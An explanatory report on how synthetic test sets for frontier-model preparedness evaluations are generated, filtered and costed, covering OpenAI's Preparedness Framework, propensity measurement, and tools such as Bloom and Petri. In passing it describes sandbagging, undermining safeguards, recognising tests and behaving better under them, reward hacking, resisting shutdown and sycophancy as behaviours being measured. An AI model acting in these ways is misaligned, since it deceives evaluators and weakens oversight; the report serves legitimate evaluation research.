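# Synthetic Datasets for Evaluating Frontier Model Preparedness, and How Evaluation Cost Grows with Dataset Size

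## What preparedness evaluations and synthetic datasets are

A preparedness evaluation tests whether an AI model has reached a level of capability, or shows a behaviour, that calls for stronger safeguards. AI developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, usually when a new model is ready for release and they must decide whether existing safeguards are enough. These capabilities could contribute to very serious harm. For instance, a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or might itself break into well-defended computer systems without human direction.

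Developers settle part of that decision in advance by writing a safety policy that names capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the policy requires specified safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published such policies. Testing plays a similar role in each of them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body on its members' practice. Developers then have to find out whether a given model has crossed a threshold. The tests consist of questions and tasks, which a program or a language model can now write by the thousand, but running them is a separate expense.

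### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates how thresholds and tests fit together. It covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The harm at stake must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

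Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of route to severe harm. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It is Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, this duty starts during development, and version 2 commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

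These thresholds describe real-world effects, and no quick test can measure how much a model would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI therefore relies on proxies called Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests of skills that approximate the dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that signals the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower investigations called Deep Dives then check the automated results. In a Deep Dive, experts may probe the model for dangerous output, or an outside group may run a laboratory study.

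Every model within the Framework's scope undergoes all the Scalable Evaluations before deployment. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a Deep Dive. It weighs the soundness of the test methods as well as the scores, so its conclusion doesn't follow automatically from any score. It sends its recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision, though OpenAI's board can reverse it. The first models released under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI reported that the group placed neither at High in any of the three areas. The company has since set out to rewrite the Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also designated a first model as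 Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Under version 2, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a score depends on how well the testers draw the capability out. The company tests with the most capable system settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It also uses the best available scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Someone may still build a better scaffold after release, which would let the same model do more.

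The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, goes further. It states that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. It also reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. These two positions are slightly at odds, because if every score is a lower bound, a low score alone rules out nothing. The precautionary approach makes them workable because it puts the burden on showing that the model falls short. Adding questions to a test can measure a model's score under one set-up more precisely, but it cannot reveal what a better set-up would have produced.

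Automated tests are central because models are released so often. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. An automated suite can run for every such update, but nobody can repeat a laboratory study with human volunteers that often. The Deep Dives are meant to confirm that the suite measures the right things. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same trade-off across the industry, where automated tests are quick but often give only a partial picture, while expert-led tests take longer but come closer to real conditions.

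*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on version 2, points out that the Framework does not detail its capability tests, which leaves open how large or varied an automated test should be. Guidance from governments is recent. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to balance cost against statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference. It also warns that automating can favour what is easy for a machine to score over what evaluators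 care about.

### Capability and propensity

Most preparedness evaluations test capability, or what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A model that refuses to answer a chemistry question performs badly but may still be competent, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses.

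Propensity is what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a model with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. The paper reports experiments on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions without the necessary knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance.

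Capabilities and propensities are also modelled differently. In the usual model of capability, a test-taker's chance of success rises steadily as its ability exceeds the demands of the task. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends this model by giving each task a lower and an upper limit, written [b_l, b_u]. A system's propensity is a single number, θ. If nothing else about the task gets in the way, the system should succeed when θ lies between the limits and fail when it lies outside them. For instance, a financial decision might call for some caution, so a system would fail if it were too reckless or too timid.

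OpenAI's thresholds concern capability, but the Framework also considers propensity for some risks that the company is still learning to measure. One is sandbagging, where a model behaves significantly differently under test than in real conditions. Another is undermining the safeguards that surround the model. OpenAI defines both as matters of "ability and propensity". A model that tends to sandbag would also make the capability tests unreliable.

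To measure a propensity, a developer needs to know how often a behaviour appears. This is the elicitation rate, the share of attempts in which the behaviour scores above a set threshold. A few verified successes on hard tasks are strong evidence of a capability, but estimating a rate reliably takes many situations and repeated attempts, which is one reason evaluators want large sets of test material. There is less official advice on propensity tests, which NAAIMES leaves outside the scope of its guidance.

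### Synthetic items and synthetic labels

Test material can come from experts. For OpenAI's biological tests under version 2, specialists developed questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. Expert questions are expensive, and suitable experts are scarce. Records of real use are a second source. They are realistic by definition, but they don't exist for a model that is not yet in use, and they rarely contain the dangerous situations that matter most.

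A synthetic evaluation set consists of test items written wholly or mainly by a program or a language model. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released a large one in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. Human experts first wrote scoring guides for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. In one example from the cooperativeness guide, a system must process a large dataset by a client's deadline. It can use a shared computing cluster and finish in one hour, or work alone for five hours, miss the deadline and lose a $500 fee. The goal is to meet the deadline, so using the cluster is correct, and only a strong enough preference for working alone leads a system to choose otherwise.

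OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 items from two fixed prompts, with ten contexts for each propensity. Every item offers a correct option, an option that expresses the bias, and a distractor that is wrong for an unrelated reason. The researchers built each item to be sensitive to only one propensity, which is rare in existing benchmarks. The number of items per propensity ranges from 48 for conformity to 420 for each of fourteen others. Romero and colleagues attribute this range to "procedural reasons" and do not derive the sizes from the precision a user of the test would need.

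GPT-4o produced the text of each item and a label giving the range of levels at which the correct option is the right choice. A label of [−2, +3] means that a system at any level from −2 to +3 should choose correctly and a system at −3 should not. Either the item or its label can be wrong while the other is sound. In a capability test the label is the answer key, so a good answer counts as a failure if the label is wrong.

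To check the labels, Romero and colleagues gave the finished items and the scoring guides to a second model, GPT-5.1, without showing it the labels GPT-4o had stored. Of the 8,374 ranges they could read, 30.5% matched the stored label exactly, and 83.2% came within one level at both ends. Exact agreement was almost 60% for the label [−2, +3] but below 9% for the two labels that stop at 0, because GPT-5.1 tended to extend the range past 0.

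These figures measure consistency between two models that worked from the same guides. Romero and colleagues say there is no ground truth for judging which model was right. The pattern still matters for anyone who plans to enlarge such a set, because random labelling errors tend to cancel out as items accumulate but a systematic difference does not. A thousand more items from the same prompts would probably have the same difference.

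### Counting the parts of a test

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new model can troubleshoot failed laboratory work. A language model writes 50 questions, each describing a procedure that went wrong and asking for the cause. Each question is an item (called a sample in some evaluation software). The new model is the target model, and one complete attempt by it at one item is a rollout. With one attempt per question, the test has 50 rollouts.

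An inference call is one request to a model for output. If the target model answers each question in a single reply, the 50 rollouts take 50 calls. Free-text answers are hard to score by rule, so the developer uses a judge model, a language model that scores the target model's output. Judging takes another 50 calls, for a total of 100. NAAIMES recommends more than one attempt per item, to show how much the answers vary by chance. Three attempts at each of the same 50 items would take 150 rollouts and 300 calls.

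Longer tasks take more turns. A turn is one reply from the target model, which might ask for the laboratory notebook, read it and ask for something else before it answers. Each turn needs at least one inference call. An evaluation step is one batch of items that the evaluation software processes together. In batches of ten, the 50 questions take five steps whether each question needs two calls or two hundred, so the number of steps in a run is a poor guide to its cost.

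Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations or skills the items represent. Fifty questions spread across instruments, procedures and types of error have much more coverage than fifty about one faulty instrument, though both sets take 100 calls. NAAIMES favours variety because it reduces the risk that quirks shared by many items will affect the result. But a generator can just as easily produce 50 more questions that reword the first 50, which doubles the number of calls to 200 and barely increases coverage.

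Suppose the indicative threshold is 35 correct answers out of 50, and the model gets 34. The developer could generate another 450 questions at little expense and run 1,000 calls instead of 100. The new questions might cover procedures that the first set missed, but they might only measure the same narrow skill more precisely, or repeat the generator's labelling mistakes ten times over. Official guidance does not yet settle when running more questions is worthwhile. NAAIMES lists as an open research question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice.

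## How synthetic evaluation sets are generated

The way a developer generates questions mostly determines whether 450 extra ones cover new procedures or just repeat the first 50. A program can fill in templates and compute the answers, a language model can write the questions, or an agent (a model that works through a task in steps) can invent a scenario and act it out with the target model. These methods differ in how varied the items are and how answers can be graded.

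### Templates with computed answers

The simplest generator is a short program that fills in a template. Suppose a developer writes this template: a baker fills t trays with r rolls each and sells s rolls, so how many are left? The program picks values for t, r and s and computes the answer, t × r − s. With 7 trays of 12 rolls and 30 sold, the answer is 54. If t runs from 2 to 9, r from 6 to 24, and s from 1 to t × r, this template yields 12,540 different questions. If the formula is right, nobody has to check each answer. But every question tests one multiplication and one subtraction, so the last few thousand add almost nothing to coverage.

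Programs can solve much harder problems than this. A program might generate a map of towns and roads, along with a question about the shortest route between two towns, and find the answer with a standard method called Dijkstra's algorithm. *Data Swarms* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) used algorithms like this one to mark models' answers to problems about networks.

A language model can add variety by writing both the question and the code that solves it. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 do this for mathematics and took the code's output as the correct answer. Human checkers found errors in about 3% of the mathematics questions. A question with a correct answer can still test the wrong skill. In one *AutoBencher* set, described as "Probability of two dependent events", a sample question asks for the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin. The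 stored answer, 0.08333, is right, but the events are independent because the die has no effect on the coin.

Templates suit problems that have a formal solution, such as arithmetic, route-finding or logic puzzles. They are of little use for testing laboratory troubleshooting, because no formula gives the reason a procedure failed.

### Questions written by language models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) describes an early large-scale use of models to write tests. The simplest approach was to ask a model for yes-or-no questions. To test for agreeableness, a model might write the statement "I try to see the best in people", which an agreeable person would endorse, and the target model would say whether it agrees. More elaborate tests went through several rounds of writing and filtering. The team produced 154 datasets, and crowdworkers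 agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Using these datasets, the team found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them.

Models tend to repeat themselves when asked for many questions at once, so newer systems plan the set before they write it. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system from Deutsche Bank. The first stage generates a test, and the second compares models' scores on it with their scores on a human-made benchmark.

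First, a person writes a short list of question types, such as geography. A model proposes topics for each type, such as "river deltas", and another model scores the topics from 1 to 10 and keeps those above a set threshold. The writing model then receives a few random topics and produces questions, such as why some rivers form deltas and others don't. A question that scores below 8 goes back with comments for revision, and the system discards it if it still scores too low after a fixed number of tries. Another step rewords questions to make them harder. The model writes the answers separately, and they go through the same loop of scoring and revision.

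In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,500 questions from each set. A judge model gave its answers an average of 8.17 out of 10 on the English human-made benchmark and 9.43 on a basic synthetic set, so the synthetic questions were easier. Removing near-duplicates lowered the score to 9.14, and adding the rewording step lowered it to 8.74. The gap was wider for a weaker model, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which scored 5.69 on the human-made questions and 6.78 on the best synthetic set. A developer therefore can't apply an indicative threshold from a human-written test unchanged to a synthetic replacement, since a model could reach it only because the questions are easier.

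*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues at Google, 2026) uses a taxonomy, a tree that divides a broad concept into narrower ones, to plan its questions. A model proposes the top two levels and experts review them. The experts disagreed too often about the third level to settle it by hand for every new test, so the team trained a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to produce it. Reviewers rated 88% of this model's output as accurate, compared with 60% before the training.

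To base the questions on documented events, a model then searches the web for published reports that discuss each term in the tree, and notes the countries and social groups involved. A prompt template combines these details with a branch of the tree to produce a question. Under "Education", for example, a branch might run from access to schools down to rural bus services, and a report about one region would supply the place and the people. Each question has a label giving its position in the tree, so evaluators can trace a model's failures to a particular branch. Rashid and colleagues tested four models on questions that called for medical advice, and counted a failure when a model answered without any warning. Adding the third level to the tree raised the average failure rate from 24.9% to 29.8%.

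A taxonomy also provides a way to measure coverage. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tree that allows 200 different combinations of categories. A set of 100 items can cover at most half of them. A set of 800 can cover each combination four times, but once the first 200 items have covered them all, the other 600 only add variety within those combinations.

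The taxonomy may have gaps. Davidson and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce taxonomies for subjects that experts had already categorized. For conceptual subjects, such as types of harm, the model's taxonomies covered 78% of the experts' categories on average, compared with 50% when it had only a single prompt. The model also proposed many sound categories that the experts had left out. If a category is missing from the taxonomy, a developer who generates ten times as many questions from it will still have none on that category, or only a few by accident.

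Model-written questions suit subjects that people can describe in words but can't reduce to a formula, including most of those in preparedness tests. Their weakness is that an answer that doesn't come from code or a published source is only as reliable as the model that wrote it, and that model may be less accurate on the subject than the one being tested.

### Searching for hard or unfamiliar items

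A planned set can still be too easy, because models tend to write questions about well-known topics. Some generators therefore use the results of earlier questions to decide what to write next.

Li and colleagues generate evaluation sets by searching over descriptions of possible datasets. For a subject such as history, GPT-4 proposes five descriptions, for instance "important events in World War II", and writes a small set of questions for each. A candidate model answers them. GPT-4 then receives every description so far, with the candidate's accuracy on each, and proposes five more that should be harder. After eight rounds, the system picks the description with the best combined score for difficulty, the spread between models' scores, and novelty. Difficulty is measured by the error rate of the best model. Novelty is high when the new set ranks models in an order that their results on older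 tests would not predict. A filter excludes obscure subjects by requiring a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

The feedback made a large difference. The best model got about 10% of human-written history questions wrong, compared with 26% on sets from a version of the system without the feedback and 44% on sets from the full system. One surprising result was that Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

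GPT-4 had access to the relevant Wikipedia articles when it wrote the questions, but the candidate model did not have them when answering. GPT-4 could therefore write questions that it might not have been able to answer without the articles. The articles also made the answers more reliable, though human checkers still found errors in about 7% of the history and science questions.

Feng and colleagues went a step further and trained the generators. They sorted an existing dataset into clusters of similar questions and trained a copy of Gemma-9B, a small Google model, on each cluster. In every round, each generator writes 200 questions and four test models answer them. When the aim is difficulty, a generator's score is:

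difficulty = 1 − (score of the best test model)

The method then uses particle swarm optimisation to adjust the generators' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. Each generator moves partly towards its own best earlier version, partly towards the best version in the group, and away from the worst. Some randomness keeps the group exploring. The method can also optimise for other qualities, such as consistent results across generated sets or similarity to real users' requests.

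For school mathematics, difficulty rose from 0.085 on held-out questions from the original dataset to 0.287 on the generated ones. It also rose, from 0.008 to 0.223, for a group of models that included GPT-4o and was not used in the search.

Searching for difficult questions can also turn up faulty ones, because they look difficult too. One published example asks what percentage of the time a leaking cup was full, but the only starting time given is that Anna began filling it "past 9:00pm", so the question has no definite answer. If the answer key contains one anyway, models will tend to miss it, and the generator will earn a high score for a faulty question. An algorithm that computes the answers would expose some of these faults, because it could not run with a number missing.

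Other searches look for any new kind of task, whether hard or easy. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model as a "scientist" to test another, the subject. The scientist looks at a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive and writes code for a new kind of task, including its instructions and scoring method. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. The scientist drops the task if it is too close to the most similar tasks in the archive. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times, and the archive records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

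With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, the scientist proposed 5,000 tasks and accepted 1,330 of them as "interestingly new". These fell into 25 groups, from logic puzzles to legal texts. One task asked the subject to take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", reverse the order of the words, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o did the first two steps but forgot to replace "dog". About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty test at the end of the run, so the search was not exhausted. However, GPT-4o judged the novelty of its own proposals, and a longer search will not produce kinds of task that it never thinks of.

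Searches of this kind are good at showing where a model fails, but they don't estimate how often it fails in ordinary use, because the failure rate depends on how much effort went into finding failures. The same caution applies to Rashid and colleagues, who judged their questions partly by how many failures the questions produced.

### Simulated scenarios and the Bloom pipeline

Single questions work poorly for testing behaviour that emerges over a conversation or while a model is using tools. Instead, another model can invent a situation and play everyone in it except the model being tested. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates this process for one chosen behaviour at a time. The paper *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) reports tests of the tool on four behaviours, including delusional sycophancy, where a model encourages a user's fantastical beliefs. In one example,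 a user thinks they can communicate telepathically with their pet.

The researcher begins with a seed file, which describes the behaviour and sets the conditions of the test. To test for delusional sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues supplied a definition and two example conversations, and limited each new conversation to five turns. The file also specifies which models to use, whether there is a simulated user, whether the target has tools and how varied the scenarios should be. Because these choices affect the result, Anthropic advises researchers to cite the seed whenever they report a Bloom score.

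Bloom then runs in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and the examples, and writes an account of what the behaviour is, how it comes about and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account to stay on the subject.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. One might involve a lonely user whose cat has started to "send" them messages. Each scenario specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target's standing instructions and how the behaviour might show itself.
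3. **Rollout.** An agent writes the opening message and plays the user, replying to whatever the target says. If the target has tools, the agent makes up their output as well. The conversation ends when it reaches the turn limit or when the agent has drawn out the behaviour.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and can score other qualities such as realism. Another model then reads the results as a whole and writes a report on the suite.

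The headline result is the elicitation rate, which in the published tests counts scores of 7 or more.

The diversity setting is the fraction of a suite's scenarios that are distinct base scenarios, and the rest are variations on them. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 has ten base scenarios, and Bloom writes four variations of each. For example, it might vary the cat owner scenario by changing the pet or the message. The suite needs 50 rollouts whatever the setting, but at 0.2 a flaw in one base scenario can affect five of them.

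Gupta and colleagues measured how much scores differed within such groups. Variants gave similar scores when their base scenario almost always or almost never produced the behaviour. Scores differed most for scenarios in between, where small changes could alter the outcome. Variants are therefore most informative about borderline situations, and a developer who wants to know how widely a behaviour occurs would do better to use more base scenarios.

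The choice of model matters at every stage. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones and Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant. In another experiment, several models acted out the same scenarios with a target instructed to become increasingly upbeat as a conversation went on. The target scored about 6 points higher than an ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 was the agent, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 was. Two developers could test the same target for the same behaviour and get quite different results because they used different models to run the test.

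An agent can simulate almost any situation that someone can describe, but the resulting scenarios have no answer key. A judge model can recognise flattery in a transcript, but it may not be able to tell whether a long proof is valid or a program works, and Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom for such questions. Bloom is also unsuitable for tests that require identical wording for every model, except single-turn tests with fixed prompts. The tools are simulated too, so if a target model deletes a file, that does not show what it would do with a real one.

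### Petri and the search for unknown behaviour

Bloom requires the researcher to know what to look for. Petri, which Anthropic released two months earlier, in October 2025, is for exploring behaviour that nobody has identified yet. It starts from seed instructions, each describing a situation to try. An auditor model holds a conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript on many qualities, such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

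Unlike Bloom's agent, Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, or write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue. These techniques help uncover rare behaviour, but the share of conversations with bad behaviour then depends heavily on how the auditor steered them, so it is a poor estimate of frequency. Bloom instead runs many scenarios without steering. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

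People still do much of the work on Petri's seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how researchers first list a wide range of possible behaviours, drawn from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They draft instructions for the promising ideas and drop any that are redundant or unclear. They try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the transcripts and revise. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. In a third version, Anthropic combined Petri with Bloom and passed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

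### Filtering the results

However a developer generates items, some will be repeats, some will have wrong answers and some will be too unrealistic to use.

Most systems find repeats by turning each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Sordo and colleagues discard any question-and-answer pair that lies within a set distance of another. Lu and colleagues use embeddings only to find a task's nearest neighbours, then prompt a model to judge whether the new task differs from them in an interesting way. The second approach requires an extra model call but can catch more repeats, because embeddings mainly reflect the subject of a text. For example, a question about a baker's rolls and one about a plumber's pipes may have distant embeddings but require the same subtraction.

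Wrong answers are harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues use a "double critic", which asks a model in one request whether an answer is correct and in a separate request whether it is incorrect. Asking both ways guards against the tendency of models to agree with whatever the question suggests. The benefit depends on how often the critic accepts right and wrong answers. If μ is the share of answers that are right before filtering, a is the chance that the critic accepts a right answer and b is the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then:

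share right after filtering = μa / (μa + (1 − μ)b)

Suppose 80% of the answers are right, and the critic accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The filter then discards 16% of the items and reduces the share with wrong answers from 20% to about 10%.

Filtering rejects more questions when the subject is harder. In the datasets that Davidson and colleagues generated, the critic rejected 2% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity threats but 61% of questions modelled on law exams, a subject where the generating model was right only 57% of the time. In a separate check on mathematics problems, the rejected items tended to be more complex than the accepted ones, even among problems that people had placed at the same level. Filtering therefore makes a set easier while removing flawed items. Davidson and colleagues tested their method mainly as a source of training data.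 Losing hard items does more harm to a preparedness test, which needs them to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

Human reviewers catch errors that models miss, but they also overlook some. Reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks from Lu and colleagues to be clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less so for very difficult tasks. Yet one task that the paper presents as a surprising success is faulty. It asks which solid matches three drawings. Read literally, the front view is 7 units tall, with a square 4 units high under a triangle 3 units high, while the side view is 5 units tall. No solid fits both views, but GPT-4o's answer, a square pyramid, still counted as correct. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that using language models to score and filter data introduces those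 models' biases.

Unrealistic details matter most in simulated scenarios, because they can lead to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Bloom's judge can score each transcript for realism, which lets researchers discard the least realistic ones, but only after they have paid for the rollouts. In Petri's second version, a classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and triggers a rewrite if the message looks implausible.

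Anthropic separates avoidable clues that a scenario is a test, such as inconsistent tool output, from clues that are part of the test's design, such as giving the model unusual authority. The classifier should remove only the avoidable clues, but the two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. The classifier and more realistic seeds together reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases where the model said outright that it was in a test. The changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models overlooked them. Several models then scored lower for taking drastic action without instructions, possibly because they never noticed the chance to do so.

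Real materials can also make audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied Petri's auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. They measured realism with a "win rate", which is higher when audit transcripts are harder to tell apart from real use. In tests for reward hacking, where a model earns credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

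## How the number of inference calls grows with the dataset

The target model has to attempt every item in a finished dataset. In the simplest test, each item is a single question, the target answers in one reply, and a program compares the answer with a stored key. The number of inference calls then equals the number of items, so 10,000 questions take 10,000 calls.

The number of evaluation steps is the number of items divided by the batch size, rounded up. In batches of 32, 10,000 items take 313 steps, and the last step holds only 16 items. Doubling the batch size to 64 would reduce the number of steps to 157, but the number of inference calls would stay the same.

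### The cost formula

Most preparedness tests need more than one call per item. The total is:

calls = M × C × N × K × (T × (1 + U) + J) + G

N is the number of items, K is the number of attempts at each item, and T is the number of turns per attempt. Each turn takes one call to the target model and U calls to models that simulate users or tool outputs. J is the number of judge calls per attempt. M is the number of target models, and C is the number of checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) tested for each. G is the number of calls used to generate the items.

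For the 50 laboratory questions described earlier, T is 1, U is 0 and J is 1, so three attempts at each question again require 300 calls.

The number of inference calls needed to run the test is the number of items, N, times the number of attempts per item times the number of models. Doubling N alone doubles the calls, and doubling all three factors multiplies them by eight.

A developer can easily multiply the number of inference calls without noticing. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a version of Bloom built on Petri, includes an example with five scenarios and two variations of each, which makes 15 items. Another example runs every item five times, and a third covers three models at two turn limits, 15 and 30. Combining these settings would turn the five base scenarios into 450 rollouts. If each turn took one target call and one simulator call, and each rollout took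 one judge call, the evaluation would need up to 20,700 calls.

The number of checkpoints evaluated can be the largest factor. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024) uses HELM, a broad benchmark with about 65,000 examples, as its test case. The paper notes that running such a benchmark at many checkpoints can cost more than the model's initial training.

How much each term inside the brackets adds to the total depends on the test. A five-turn conversation with one simulator call per turn and one judge call takes 11 calls. Asking the judge for five separate scores, as Gupta and colleagues did to test its consistency, would raise this to 15. For a single question with no simulated user, the same change triples the number of calls, from two to six.

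### Bloom's published benchmark

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour. That makes 4 × 16 × 3 × 100 = 19,200 rollouts. If each rollout has five turns, with one target-model call and one simulator call per turn, plus a single judge call, then each rollout takes 11 calls and the benchmark takes 211,200.

The actual turn settings differed between behaviours. Delusional sycophancy and self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement) had five turns. Self-preferential bias, where a model favours its own work when it should be a neutral judge, had one. Instructed sabotage, where the target is told to carry out a hidden harmful task, had 15. The table is still based on the assumption of one simulator call per turn and one judge call.

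| Behaviour | Turns | Calls per rollout | Rollouts | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional sycophancy | 5 | 11 | 4,800 | 52,800 |
| Self-preservation | 5 | 11 | 4,800 | 52,800 |
| Self-preferential bias | 1 | 3 | 4,800 | 14,400 |
| Instructed sabotage | 15 | 31 | 4,800 | 148,800 |
| All four | | | 19,200 | 268,800 |

The corrected total is 27% higher than the first estimate. Sabotage accounts for a quarter of the rollouts but 55% of the calls. Dropping one of its three suites would save 49,600 calls, more than three times as many as the whole test for self-preferential bias uses.

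The true figure could be lower, because Bloom's agent ends some conversations early, as it did in 45% of runs in one experiment with a 25-turn limit. A model that misbehaves readily may therefore take fewer calls to test than one that never does. The true figure could also be higher if the target used several tools in one turn and the agent needed a separate call to simulate each.

None of this includes writing the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues generated new suites for every model, so the benchmark needed 19,200 scenarios. Twelve suites shared by all 16 models would have needed 1,200. G appears once in the formula if a developer writes a fixed set and reuses it, but must be counted again for every model if the developer regenerates the set each time.

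Regenerating the dataset for each model increases the total number of calls by a larger proportion when rollouts are short. Suppose it takes four calls to write and check an item, and a developer tests 16 models on 100 items each. If each item is a five-turn conversation that takes 11 calls, a fixed set takes 18,000 calls in total and regenerated sets take 24,000, a third more. If each item is a single question that takes one call to answer and one to judge, the totals are 3,600 and 9,600, so regeneration takes about 2.7 times as many calls.

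A fixed set also gives every model the same items, so a difference in scores can't come from one model getting easier scenarios. However, the items may leak into the training data of later models. Petri Bloom saves its scenarios as files that a developer can edit and reuse, and Meridian Labs recommends leaving them in place for reproducibility.

### Why tokens can grow faster than calls

Calls differ greatly in size. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. A model doesn't store earlier calls, so in a long task the software usually sends the whole history again at every turn.

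If each turn adds s tokens, the model reads s tokens at the first turn, 2s at the second and so on. The total over T turns is:

input tokens = s × T(T + 1) / 2

At s tokens per turn, five turns take 15s input tokens and 50 turns take 1,275s, so ten times as many turns require 85 times as much input. If s is 500, the totals are 7,500 and 637,500 tokens.

The ratio is lower if there is a long opening prompt, because the input it adds grows only in proportion to the number of turns. With 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at the start, 50 turns take about 27 times as much input as five. A simulated user also has to reread the conversation, but the input to a judge that reads the finished transcript once grows only in proportion to the transcript's length.

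Developers rarely know T in advance. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an agent took 7 to 18 turns on the same task with identical settings. By the formula, the longest run would read about six times as much input as the shortest. Budgeting from the average number of turns therefore underestimates the input. For example, a run of 7 turns and a run of 18 average 99.5s tokens, but the formula gives only 84.4s for their average length of 12.5 turns.

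One remedy is to cap the history. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows that if each turn sends no more than a fixed amount of text, total input grows linearly with the number of turns. With 500 new tokens per turn and a cap of 4,000, sending the full history takes about 6 times as much input as sending the capped history at 100 turns, and 13 times as much at 200. But a cap can change what the test measures, because a target that has lost its instructions for a hidden task by turn 40 will look harmless.

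Caching lowers the price without removing any text. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less for that part, typically a tenth of the normal price, when the next call begins with the same text. At that discount, if each turn adds s tokens and we ignore the opening prompt, five turns cost as much as 6s tokens at full price and 50 turns cost as much as 172.5s. Fifty turns therefore cost about 29 times as much as five, compared with 85 times without caching.

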